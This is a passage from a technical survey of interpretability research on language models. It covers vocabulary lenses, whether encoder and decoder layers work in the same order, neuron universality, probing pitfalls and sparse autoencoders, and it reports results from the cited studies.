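Projection also gives models with the same vocabulary a common set of coordinates, because rotating a model's entire residual stream also rotates its embeddings, so the rotation cancels out. Dar and colleagues used this to compare two BERT models trained from different random seeds, and found that each layer corresponded well to the layer at the same depth in the other model. They also transferred a classifier for film reviews from one model to another without further training. The transferred classifier reached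 70% accuracy in 30% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The method worked on BERT despite the non-linear step in its output head, but the low success rate of the transfers suggests that the common coordinates capture only part of what the models have learned.

Like the logit lens, weight projection assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. This assumption can fail, even in a model designed to be easy to interpret. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes such a model, in which each feed-forward unit combines two numbers between 0 and 1 so that it responds, for instance, only when two features are both present. What the units in the middle layers write is still unreadable through the output matrix alone. A tuned lens for each layer made the computation behind a prediction visible several layers earlier.

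### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that the tuned lens is too good at predicting the output. Working at Anthropic, they wanted to find concepts that a model uses on the way to its answer, including words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Their Jacobian lens is based on the effects of small changes:

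1. Run the model on a text and choose a vector h in some layer.
2. Calculate how a small change in each coordinate of h would change each coordinate of the final vectors, both at that position and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
3. Average the tables over many positions and 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for the layer.
4. To read a vector, multiply it by J, then apply the model's normalisation and output matrix as usual.

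If the later layers of the three-word model always rotated the state back by 90 degrees, J would equal that rotation, and the lens would output "cat". The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged. Because J includes effects on later positions, the lens can show words that the model might produce later, even if they are unlikely to come next.

| Method | How it gets from a layer to the vocabulary | What researchers fit to data |
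|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's own output matrix | Nothing |
| BERTnesia | A new non-linear head | The head, to predict the correct masked words |
| Tuned lens | A linear map, then the model's output matrix | The map, to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | A linear map, then the model's output matrix | The map, as an average of measured effects |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt required the model to work out a known concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next word of the output. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens found more of the intermediate concepts on all six sets, and the tuned lens found the fewest. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting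 the model's actual next word, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

The choice of test favours the Jacobian lens, since Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to predict the output. But one result still raises doubts about the tuned lens as a repair for the logit lens. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the vector b, which is the same for every text. At those depths, the tuned lens had mostly learned which words are common and captured little about the particular text. The Jacobian lens did not produce meaningful words there either.

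### Information that is readable and information that the model uses

An intermediate concept displayed by a lens may be a by-product that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts inside the model. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the intermediate vector pointed in the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant". When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

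On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, so the method wasn't just inserting the new answer. Swaps using directions from the logit and tuned lenses changed the answer substantially less often.

Other experiments show that a word can be readable without being used. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the lens's direction for the passage's language with its direction for another language. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, a swap to French changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. "Spanish" was about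 equally readable in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

The lens can also fail to show information that the model uses, so finding nothing with it is weak evidence that the information is missing. In a text with lines of a fixed width, the model started new lines in roughly the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. Yet no number appeared in the lens's output, and swapping one number's direction for another's had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Similarly, in Oskin's purpose-built model, most feed-forward units responded selectively to the input, but only about half wrote something that corresponded to a category of words.

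The researchers did most of these swaps on Anthropic's commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. They have published their code, and *J-Space*, a walkthrough on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. The lens also works only for concepts whose name is a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that its top words sometimes make no sense to them.

BERTnesia includes no comparable intervention, so "Philadelphia" at layer 10 may have been part of BERT's computation or only something a trained head could derive. One could test this by replacing the direction for "Philadelphia" at that layer with the direction for another city and checking whether the last layer's ranking of the two cities changes. Until then, the evidence that intermediate predictions play a causal role comes from decoder models.

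## Whether layers work in the same order in encoders and decoders

Lenses usually show little in the first layers of a decoder and a settled prediction near the end, so layers at different depths seem to do different work. Academic NLP researchers reported in 2019 that BERT processes grammar before meaning. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that decoders first join pieces of words, then deal with abstract ideas, and finally turn words back into tokens. The two accounts agree most about the early layers and describe different things in the last ones, partly because BERT and GPT have different training objectives.

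### How researchers assigned grammar to layers of BERT

Older language software often worked in a fixed order. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and linked mentions of the same person or thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

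They used edge probing, in which a classifier predicts a label from BERT's vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence. Given the vectors for "chased" and "a mouse", for example, it should label the mouse as the thing chased. The classifier receives no other input, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. BERT's weights stay fixed while the classifier is trained.

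There were eight labelling tasks and two measures of depth. For the first measure, the classifier receives a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights along with the task. If sₗ is the weight of layer l, then

centre of gravity = Σ l × sₗ

For the second measure, the researchers trained a series of classifiers. The first sees only the embeddings (layer 0), the next also sees layer 1, and so on. If Δₗ is the improvement in the score when layer l becomes available, then

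expected layer = Σ (l × Δₗ) / Σ Δₗ

Suppose a classifier on a four-layer model scores 60 with layer 0 alone, then 70, 78, 80 and 80 as layers 1 to 4 are added in turn. The improvements are 10, 8, 2 and 0, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 1.6. The centre of gravity for the same task could be much higher if the classifier gives most of its weight to layer 3.

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the scores for many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggested that shallow statistics are enough for the easy cases. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already right at layer 0, before BERT had used any context.

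The two measures therefore place tasks at different layers, but Tenney and colleagues read both as showing the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. Other tasks were hard to place. Many names could be classified after layer 1, yet scores on that task kept improving up to the highest layers. Scores on two tasks about meaning improved gradually across nearly the whole network. In the 12-layer BERT-base, tasks generally appeared in the same order and at about the same relative depth.

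Single sentences often depart from this order. Tenney and colleagues give the example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". By layer 2 or 3, the classifiers had identified "toronto" as the thing being beaten. They changed its type from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7, so the semantic role came before the type of name, the reverse of the usual sequence.

### Whether the order survives a statistical test

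Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim with correlations instead of judging it by eye. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the traditional order (r = 0.933). The centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), which could easily be chance with so few tasks.

They also objected to the expected layer itself. In the four-layer example, an improvement of 5 points at every layer would give an expected layer of 2.5, although nothing in particular happens there. Improvements on the tasks about meaning were spread most evenly across the layers, so these tasks could get a high expected layer without belonging to the upper layers. The evenness of a task's improvements correlated with the traditional order almost as strongly as its expected layer did.

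As an alternative, Niu and colleagues used the published charts to rank the 24 layers by how much each improved the score, then compared this ranking with the order of the layers. The result would be 1 if the first layer helped most, the second layer next most, and so on. Lower values indicate that a task relies more on deeper layers.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.659 |
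| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Phrases | 0.413 |
| Names | 0.377 |
| Properties of participants | 0.370 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Relations between names or nouns | 0.261 |

Parts of speech clearly come in the early layers. The gaps between the remaining tasks are small, and coreference comes slightly before phrases instead of last. Every value is positive, so improvements tended to be larger in lower layers for all eight tasks. For six of them, the first layer was the most useful.

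Another 2019 study, by Jawahar and co-authors, placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues found a moderate rank correlation of 0.596 between this order and the layers where each task scored highest. The correlation fell to 0.269 when they left out the surface tasks. Some scores also barely changed with depth. For example, a tense classifier's scores on layers 6 and 11 differed by 0.3 percentage points.

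They then built a probe that can weight the layers differently for each sentence. It separated surface tasks from the others but didn't separate tasks about syntax from tasks about meaning. The layer it weighted most varied with the sentence and with the probe's random starting weights. These results aren't decisive either, because the method assumes that the probe's attention weights show how important each layer is.

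*Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) examines what BERT predicts for masked words at each layer instead of using trained probes. It found the localisation that probing studies had reported, but the layers for syntax and meaning differed between categories of words. Taken together, the evidence supports a rough progression from surface information to everything else, but not a fixed layer, or even a reliable order, for syntax and meaning.

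### Information that BERT contains but may not use

Both measures of depth show where a classifier can find information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses such information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors. They removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier could do better than guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's word-prediction layer to predict words from the altered vectors.

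Removing anything from a vector may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for masked positions, where BERT predicted about 57% of the words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
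| Detailed part of speech | 78.3% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name | 90.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

In the clearest contrast, a probe recognised broad parts of speech and phrase starts about equally well, but removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, while removing phrase-start information lowered it by less than one. Giving the correct part of speech back to the model and retraining the prediction layer restored the accuracy. The test failed for dependency labels because the procedure removed every direction in the vector.

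This experiment concerns only the last step of BERT. Phrase boundaries might matter in earlier layers and be left over at the end, as Elazar and colleagues suggested. Even so, the result weakens the idea that BERT works through a pipeline. Tenney and colleagues' order describes when information becomes available to a probe. If a probe finds one kind of information before another, the second does not necessarily depend on the first. Tenney and colleagues had acknowledged this general limit of probing.

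### Joining word pieces and splitting them again

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied depth through individual neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they trained decoders with up to 64 layers and a modified feed-forward layer in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. This made many neurons easier to interpret. They then looked at which texts activated neurons at different depths.

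Many early neurons respond to words that the tokenizer has split. One is active on "ing" when it follows "Trend", so it effectively detects "Trending". Others respond to a token in a particular context. Three neurons respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but not to the English word. The researchers called this de-tokenization.

Neurons in the middle layers often represent more abstract ideas. For example, one is active on numbers only when they count people. Late neurons often do the opposite of the early ones, turning words back into tokens. When the model is writing "stragglers", which the tokenizer cuts into "st", "rag" and "glers", one neuron in the last layer is active on "st" and raises the probability of "rag". Another is active on "n" and raises the probability of "app", which helps the model write "nappies".

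Elhage and colleagues presented these as selected examples from an informal search and called the overall pattern very preliminary. They had found little of it in ordinary models. Geva and colleagues had already seen shallow patterns in lower feed-forward layers and semantic ones in higher layers of an ordinary decoder, so the modified design is less likely to explain the whole trend.

Earlier work in academic NLP also found attention heads that join word pieces. In 2019, Correia, Niculae and Martins described a head in a translation model that merges the pieces of a word. Later work on decoders called heads with a similar function "subjoiner heads". Such a head has to act before a feed-forward neuron at "ing" can detect the earlier piece "Trend".

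### Deleting and swapping the layers of decoders

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) intervened on the layers of trained decoders from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment they skipped a layer, and in another they swapped two neighbouring layers, so that the layers ran in the order 1-2-4-3-5, for example. They did not retrain the models, and measured how much the predictions changed on text from a large public collection.

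The models kept between 72% and 95% of their original accuracy at picking the next token, but the damage depended on which layers were changed. Changing the first layer was disastrous in every model. Swapping the last two layers was almost as bad in some models but did little harm in GPT-2. The middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

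Combining this result with other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

1. In detokenization, early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names. Attention to nearby tokens is highest in these layers and declines with depth. One head in the second layer of a Pythia model attends from the last piece of a word such as "shenanigans" to its first piece.
2. In feature engineering, the model works out what words mean in context. A probe that had to tell a river bank from a robbed bank did best on the middle layers, where the logit lens still spread its prediction over many tokens.
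3. In prediction ensembling, which begins around the midpoint, neurons that strongly promote a few tokens become more common. They are most common about 85% of the way through the model.
4. In residual sharpening, neurons that strongly suppress a few tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the feed-forward layers make larger changes to the residual stream.

The researchers call the stages a hypothesis, and the names go somewhat beyond the measurements. In some Pythia models, for instance, the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers, so "sharpening" is the wrong word there. The neuron counts are based on the weights, which show which tokens a neuron can promote but not how much the model depends on that neuron.

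The deletion results also need care, because the robustness of the middle layers may come from the transformer's design and reveal little about what those layers do. Belrose and colleagues had already deleted layers from a transformer and found that only the first was crucial. They connected this to a 2016 finding by Veit and co-authors that image models with residual connections survive the loss of a layer, while models without them do not. If a layer only adds to the residual stream, skipping it leaves in place everything that the earlier layers added.

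The answer also depends on the test. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) examined Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with layers deleted or inserted. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the shallow layers mattered most. But on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and HumanEval's programming tasks, the altered models got nothing right. Small errors can add up in long answers. A model that picks the original token 95% of the time would reproduce a 100-token answer only 0.6% of the time if its errors were independent, although some deviations might be harmless.

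### How well the two orders match

| Depth | BERT, by probing | Decoders, by neurons | Decoders, by the four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Surface information and parts of speech | Word pieces joined, words recognised in a given language | Nearby tokens combined |
| Middle | Syntax and meaning, with much overlap | Abstract ideas | Features of words in context |
| Late | Further improvement on tasks about meaning | Words turned back into tokens | Prediction formed, then adjusted |

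BERT-era analysis and circuits research both find that early layers process individual words and their surroundings. The first attention layer can combine only the embeddings, so anything that depends on an earlier result has to be computed in a later layer. Recognising "Trending" takes one such combining step, but understanding a sentence about a trend may take many. This order could therefore follow from how transformers compute, whatever the training objective.

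The match is still loose, since assigning a part of speech and joining two word pieces are different tasks. The restriction on attention in a decoder also affects how joining can work, because only the last piece of a word can gather information from all the others, whereas every piece can in BERT.

BERT's probing order has no equivalent of the last two decoder stages. Tenney and colleagues tested for linguistic labels, and such a test can't detect a layer that prepares the output. The comparison by Voita, Sennrich and Titov suggests that the top layers do differ, since information about the input token returned there only in the masked-word model. BERT might also have late neurons that turn a word into its pieces, but they would have to write the piece for the current position instead of the next one.

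The best direct comparison is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which applied the same probes to 25 models, including the encoders BERT and DeBERTa and the decoders GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Li and Subramani trained one probe to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another to identify its inflection, such as past tense. They also trained probes on arbitrary labels to see how much a probe could memorise.

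In every model, probes found a word's dictionary form most easily in the early layers. Linear probes were usually 80% to 100% accurate there, but their accuracy declined in later layers, falling from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa. The accuracy of non-linear probes declined less, so part of the information changes form instead of disappearing. Probes found inflection at every depth with 90% to 100% accuracy.

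Encoders and modern decoders therefore hold the identity of a word in similar layers. This is partly expected, because the embedding at the bottom of the model is a vector for that token. Inflection, a grammatical property, is not tied to any particular stage. The study supports the claim that the two orders begin the same way, but not that layers generally proceed from grammar to meaning.

Interventions provide some evidence that early decoder layers do handle grammar. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) identified a few neurons in each feed-forward layer that respond very differently to similar inputs. Blocking only the negative values these neurons receive before the non-linear function made the models much worse at predicting text and at grammar tests such as BLiMP. Disrupting enough other neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount harmed grammar much less. The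 affected neurons mainly separate words such as determiners and prepositions, and the effects were strongest in early layers. This is closer to Tenney and colleagues' early syntax than anything in the four stages is.

### Whether a stage has a boundary

The first layer is the best candidate for a separate stage, because every decoder that Lad and colleagues tested broke down without it. They describe this layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, which can't be quite right because its attention heads can also take information from earlier tokens.

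*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that use this information to respond to high-level properties of the context. In some of the layer's heads, the softmax denominator stays about the same as long as the text contains a similar mix of tokens. Each token then makes a nearly fixed contribution, and the heads' combined output is close to a weighted summary of the surrounding text. The researchers found the neurons using the model's weights and a single sample text, from which they estimated the denominators. Some of the neurons had not been active on that text.

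So even the first layer doesn't use only nearby tokens. The three neurons for "die" also suggest this, because a model can't tell whether the word is German or Dutch without looking at other words. Early layers may attend mostly to nearby tokens while some of their neurons already respond to the language or subject of a passage.

The boundaries between stages are less distinct in higher layers. Lad and colleagues compared the vectors from different layers and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar outputs, which is some evidence for separate stages. But attention to nearby tokens declines gradually, and neurons that promote tokens become more common over many layers. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers also does little harm, so their exact order can't matter much for most predictions.

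The curves are averages over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide differences between kinds of token. In BERT, the layer at which a probe finds the right answer varies from sentence to sentence, and a word such as "toronto" can go through the steps in a different order. In both kinds of model, "stage" therefore mostly describes what layers at a certain depth do more than other layers on average, and a single token doesn't necessarily pass through the stages one at a time.

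## Whether single neurons have single meanings

Calling a neuron a detector for one word or idea assumes that it has a single function. Academic NLP researchers found promising examples of such neurons before BERT. Saphra and Wiegreffe list studies from 2017 onwards that linked individual neurons to sentiment, grammar, bias or particular sequences of words. Later work in both communities suggests that these neurons are a minority, and that a neuron can seem meaningful when it isn't.

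Researchers also use "neuron" to mean different things. In work on recurrent models and much of the work on BERT, it means one coordinate of the vector for a word. In research on GPT-type models, it usually means a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, with its own key and value.

### Neurons that translation models share

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) looked for important neurons without deciding in advance what they should detect. It assumed that separately trained models learn similar properties of language, so a neuron with a close counterpart in another model is probably important.

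They trained 18 recurrent models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language, and three simply reproduced the English input. The three models for each language learned from different parts of the data. Each model turned every English word into a vector of 500 numbers, and each of these coordinates counted as a neuron. The main ranking gave neuron i the score

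score(i) = max |ρ(i, j)|

where j runs over all neurons in the other models. The correlation ρ is 1 if two neurons rise and fall together and −1 if one rises whenever the other falls. The score ignores the sign because one model may mark the present tense with positive values and another with negative ones.

To test the ranking, Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero after a model had processed a sentence but before it generated the translation. In an English-to-Spanish model, erasing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by only 2 to 3. They also ranked directions that combine many neurons. Erasing five of these directions lowered the score by 15 points, so single neurons may not be the most natural units even in these models.

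Many of the top neurons tracked simple properties. A word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variation in one neuron, and the word's identity explained 94% in another. Other neurons responded to grammar or punctuation. One neuron in an English-to-Arabic model was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular verbs such as "held". It also responded weakly to nouns such as "videos", probably because they end like "recalls". Its best match in a French model had a correlation of −0.69, but no match exceeded 0.33 in absolute value in the models that copied English, a task for which tracking tense is of little use.

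Bau and colleagues then changed neurons' activations to control the translation. They chose the neurons that best predicted a property of the translated word, and set them to values based on their average activations for that property. They counted a change as successful if the corresponding word in the translation had the desired property. The table shows the highest success rates for English-to-Spanish translation.

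| Change | Neurons altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present tense to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender (masculine or feminine) | 5 | 21% |

At the best setting for tense, the BLEU score fell by about 2 points. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 820 became present and only 85 stayed in the past. Most of the others lost their tense. Bau and colleagues suspected that number and gender are harder to control because information about them is spread across more neurons.

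### Neurons that GPT-2 models share

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to feed-forward neurons, citing Bau and colleagues among their inspirations. They compared five GPT-2 models of the same size that differed only in random seed, and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens.

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 feed-forward neurons, so even a neuron without a true counterpart will correlate with something. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked for each neuron's best match among random mixtures of the other model's neurons. These mixtures contain much the same information, but no longer keep the neurons separate. The measure is

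excess(i) = average over the other models of (best ρ with a neuron − best ρ with a mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the average correlation of its best matches exceeded that of the best mixtures by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 Medium qualified, or 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

The cut-off is arbitrary, as they acknowledge. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for GPT-2 Small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* and found that 5.7% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.5, 11.3% with 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. The share is small in each case, but it depends heavily on how "universal" is defined.

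Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that detect something specific. Most have a clear interpretation. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to negation, to medical texts or to a comma in the previous token. Some depend only on a token's position in the text, like many of the top neurons in the translation models.

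A few neurons are easier to understand by their effects. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium makes a head in the next layer attend more to the start marker, which reduces the head's output. In the model's median head, the vector from the start marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. The neuron therefore helps switch the head off, which supports the no-op explanation of attention sinks.

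Nandan and colleagues also ran an experiment on GPT-2 much like the erasure test on translation models. Silencing all the universal neurons changed GPT-2's predictions a lot, but silencing all the others changed them very little. This would mean that GPT-2 hardly needs about 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which is surprising enough to need an independent check. When they silenced neurons one layer at a time, the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Much of the overall damage may therefore come from the first layer, which decoders are known to depend on.

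### What the correlations measure

A high correlation between two neurons shows that they respond to the same inputs, but not that the models compute these responses in the same way or use them for the same purpose. The neurons may even detect different things that often appear together, such as fur and dogs' bodies in pictures.

The two samples differ in almost every other respect:

| | Bau and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
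|---|---|---|
| Models | Recurrent, for translating or copying | GPT-2 and Pythia decoders |
| Neuron | Coordinate of a word's vector | Hidden unit of a feed-forward layer |
| Differences between models | Training text and, in many pairs, target language | Random seed |
| Control for chance matches | None | Random mixtures of neurons |
| Result | A ranking | The share above a cut-off |

The small share in GPT-2 therefore doesn't contradict the earlier findings. Bau and colleagues ranked their neurons, which doesn't show how many had true counterparts, and they never estimated that number. Their results show that shared neurons matter more than unshared ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons are shared, even though they kept the architecture and training data the same to make matches as likely as possible. They took this as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for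 explaining most of what a network does.

### Why researchers disagreed about interpretable neurons

In 2020, Geva and colleagues found a pattern for every feed-forward neuron they sampled. A year later, Elhage and colleagues reported little success in finding interpretable neurons in language models. The two statements seem to conflict because they rest on different standards.

Geva and colleagues accepted patterns shared by only a few of the 25 texts that best matched a neuron. On average, they found 3.6 patterns per neuron, each covering only about five texts if the patterns did not overlap. Circuits researchers wanted one description that fits nearly everything a neuron responds to. A neuron with three or four unrelated patterns fails that standard, and they call it polysemantic. For example, one neuron in the image models studied in *Zoom In* responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the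 fronts of cars.

So both groups may have seen the same kind of neuron and described it differently. But the match is uncertain, because a single neuron's patterns may be related. For example, a neuron that responds to television shows could have one pattern for programme names and another for broadcast dates. Someone would have to judge whether each neuron's patterns are related, because the average of 3.6 doesn't show this.

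Both research communities found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite *Zoom In* and a 2020 paper by Mu and Andreas for this observation.

### Patterns that change with the text

A neuron may also seem to have a single meaning because researchers tested it on only one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave BERT sentences from four collections and represented each sentence by the final vector at [CLS]. They called each coordinate of this vector a neuron and looked at the ten sentences with the highest value on a given neuron.

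Coordinate 221 seemed to represent the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, a question-and-answer site. The top sentences asked about songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In passages from Wikipedia, the same coordinate picked out sentences that began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, it picked out people handling objects, such as taking a business card from a pocket. The average coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

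Readers found a pattern in 80% of sets of top sentences for real coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining patterns everywhere, although some found far more than others. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, even if that direction has no general meaning.

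They also found some evidence of general meanings. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as coordinate 275 increased. For 1.9% of pairs of a coordinate and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the coordinate in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. Reading the ten top sentences is a poor way to find such trends.

These results apply less directly to feed-forward neurons. A feed-forward layer applies its non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, so individual units have a special role in the computation. The gates of a recurrent network also act on each coordinate separately. In a transformer's residual stream, most of the computation would be the same if the directions were rotated, so there is little reason to expect single coordinates to mean more than random directions. BERT's outlier dimensions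 are an exception. The warning about datasets still applies to feed-forward neurons, because Geva and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles, and the same neurons might have shown other patterns in novels.

### Information that a neuron holds but the model does not use

Another common method is to train a probe and see which neurons it relies on. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranked neurons this way and also by how strongly they correlated with neurons in other networks. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied a probe to pretrained transformers and found that a few neurons were enough to recognise some categories, such as interjections, while information about other categories was spread over many neurons.

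Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two problems with this method. They studied the 768 coordinates of a multilingual BERT and compared three ways to rank them for properties such as tense or gender:

- The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking uses a probe that assumes each coordinate follows a bell curve.
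- The averages ranking uses no probe and puts the coordinates whose average differs most between, say, past and present at the top.

Researchers judged a ranking of coordinates by how well a probe performed with the top ones, but this score depends partly on the probe. Antverg and Belinkov found cases in which one probe did better with the worst coordinates than another did with the best. The Gaussian probe also owed some of its success to memorising which words had which label.

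The other problem is that BERT may not use the information a probe finds. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top coordinates and observed which word BERT produced. Setting coordinates to zero was uninformative, because BERT's output usually stayed the same even after they erased about 400 of the 768 in layer 2. They had more success when they moved each coordinate towards its average for the desired property:

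new value = old value + α × (average for the desired form − average for the current form)

Here α is larger for higher-ranked coordinates. The intervention succeeded if BERT produced the same word in a different form, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 coordinates succeeded for 37% of words, while setting 50 coordinates to zero never succeeded. The table shows the results for English tense in the last layer, at the point where changing more coordinates stopped helping.

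| Ranking | Coordinates changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60 | 51% |
| Gaussian | 120 | 41% |
| Averages | 30 | 46% |

The Gaussian ranking was the best at choosing small sets of coordinates for a probe but usually the worst for changing BERT's output. The coordinates most informative to a probe are therefore not always the ones that most affect the model's output. The averages ranking was the most efficient, though it caused more unintended errors.

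Changing tense in BERT took dozens of coordinates, while a single neuron was often enough in the recurrent translation model. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would expect this contrast if single coordinates have a more distinct role in recurrent networks.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Circuits researchers have focused on explaining polysemantic neurons and finding a better unit of analysis. Their main explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

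For example, a vector of two numbers can represent three topics:

- music: (1, 0)
- law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sport: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text is about music, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three topic directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only music. If the text is about music and law, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right topics are still recognisable, at half strength. With all three topics, the vectors sum to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. A researcher who looked at the vector's first number alone would find that it responds to every topic and call it polysemantic.

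Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition occurs. A network with no more features than neurons could also have polysemantic neurons if it stored its features along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It takes a vector x from the model and computes

s = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = sW₂ + b₂

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most of the numbers in s at or near zero. Each number in s measures how active one feature is, and the matching row of W₂ is that feature's direction. In the example, a perfect autoencoder would have three features, one for each topic.

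These formulas have the same form as a feed-forward layer, with W₁ holding the keys and W₂ the values, so one can ask whether an autoencoder's features are easier to understand than the model's neurons.

### Neurons compared with autoencoder features

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on five decoders. The table shows results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, where the autoencoder has 16,384 features and the feed-forward layer has 9,216 neurons. The second column of figures shows results when only the ten most active neurons at each token are kept.

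| Measure | All neurons | Ten most active | Autoencoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts activity | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Accuracy of a probe on a few features | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Separation of properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
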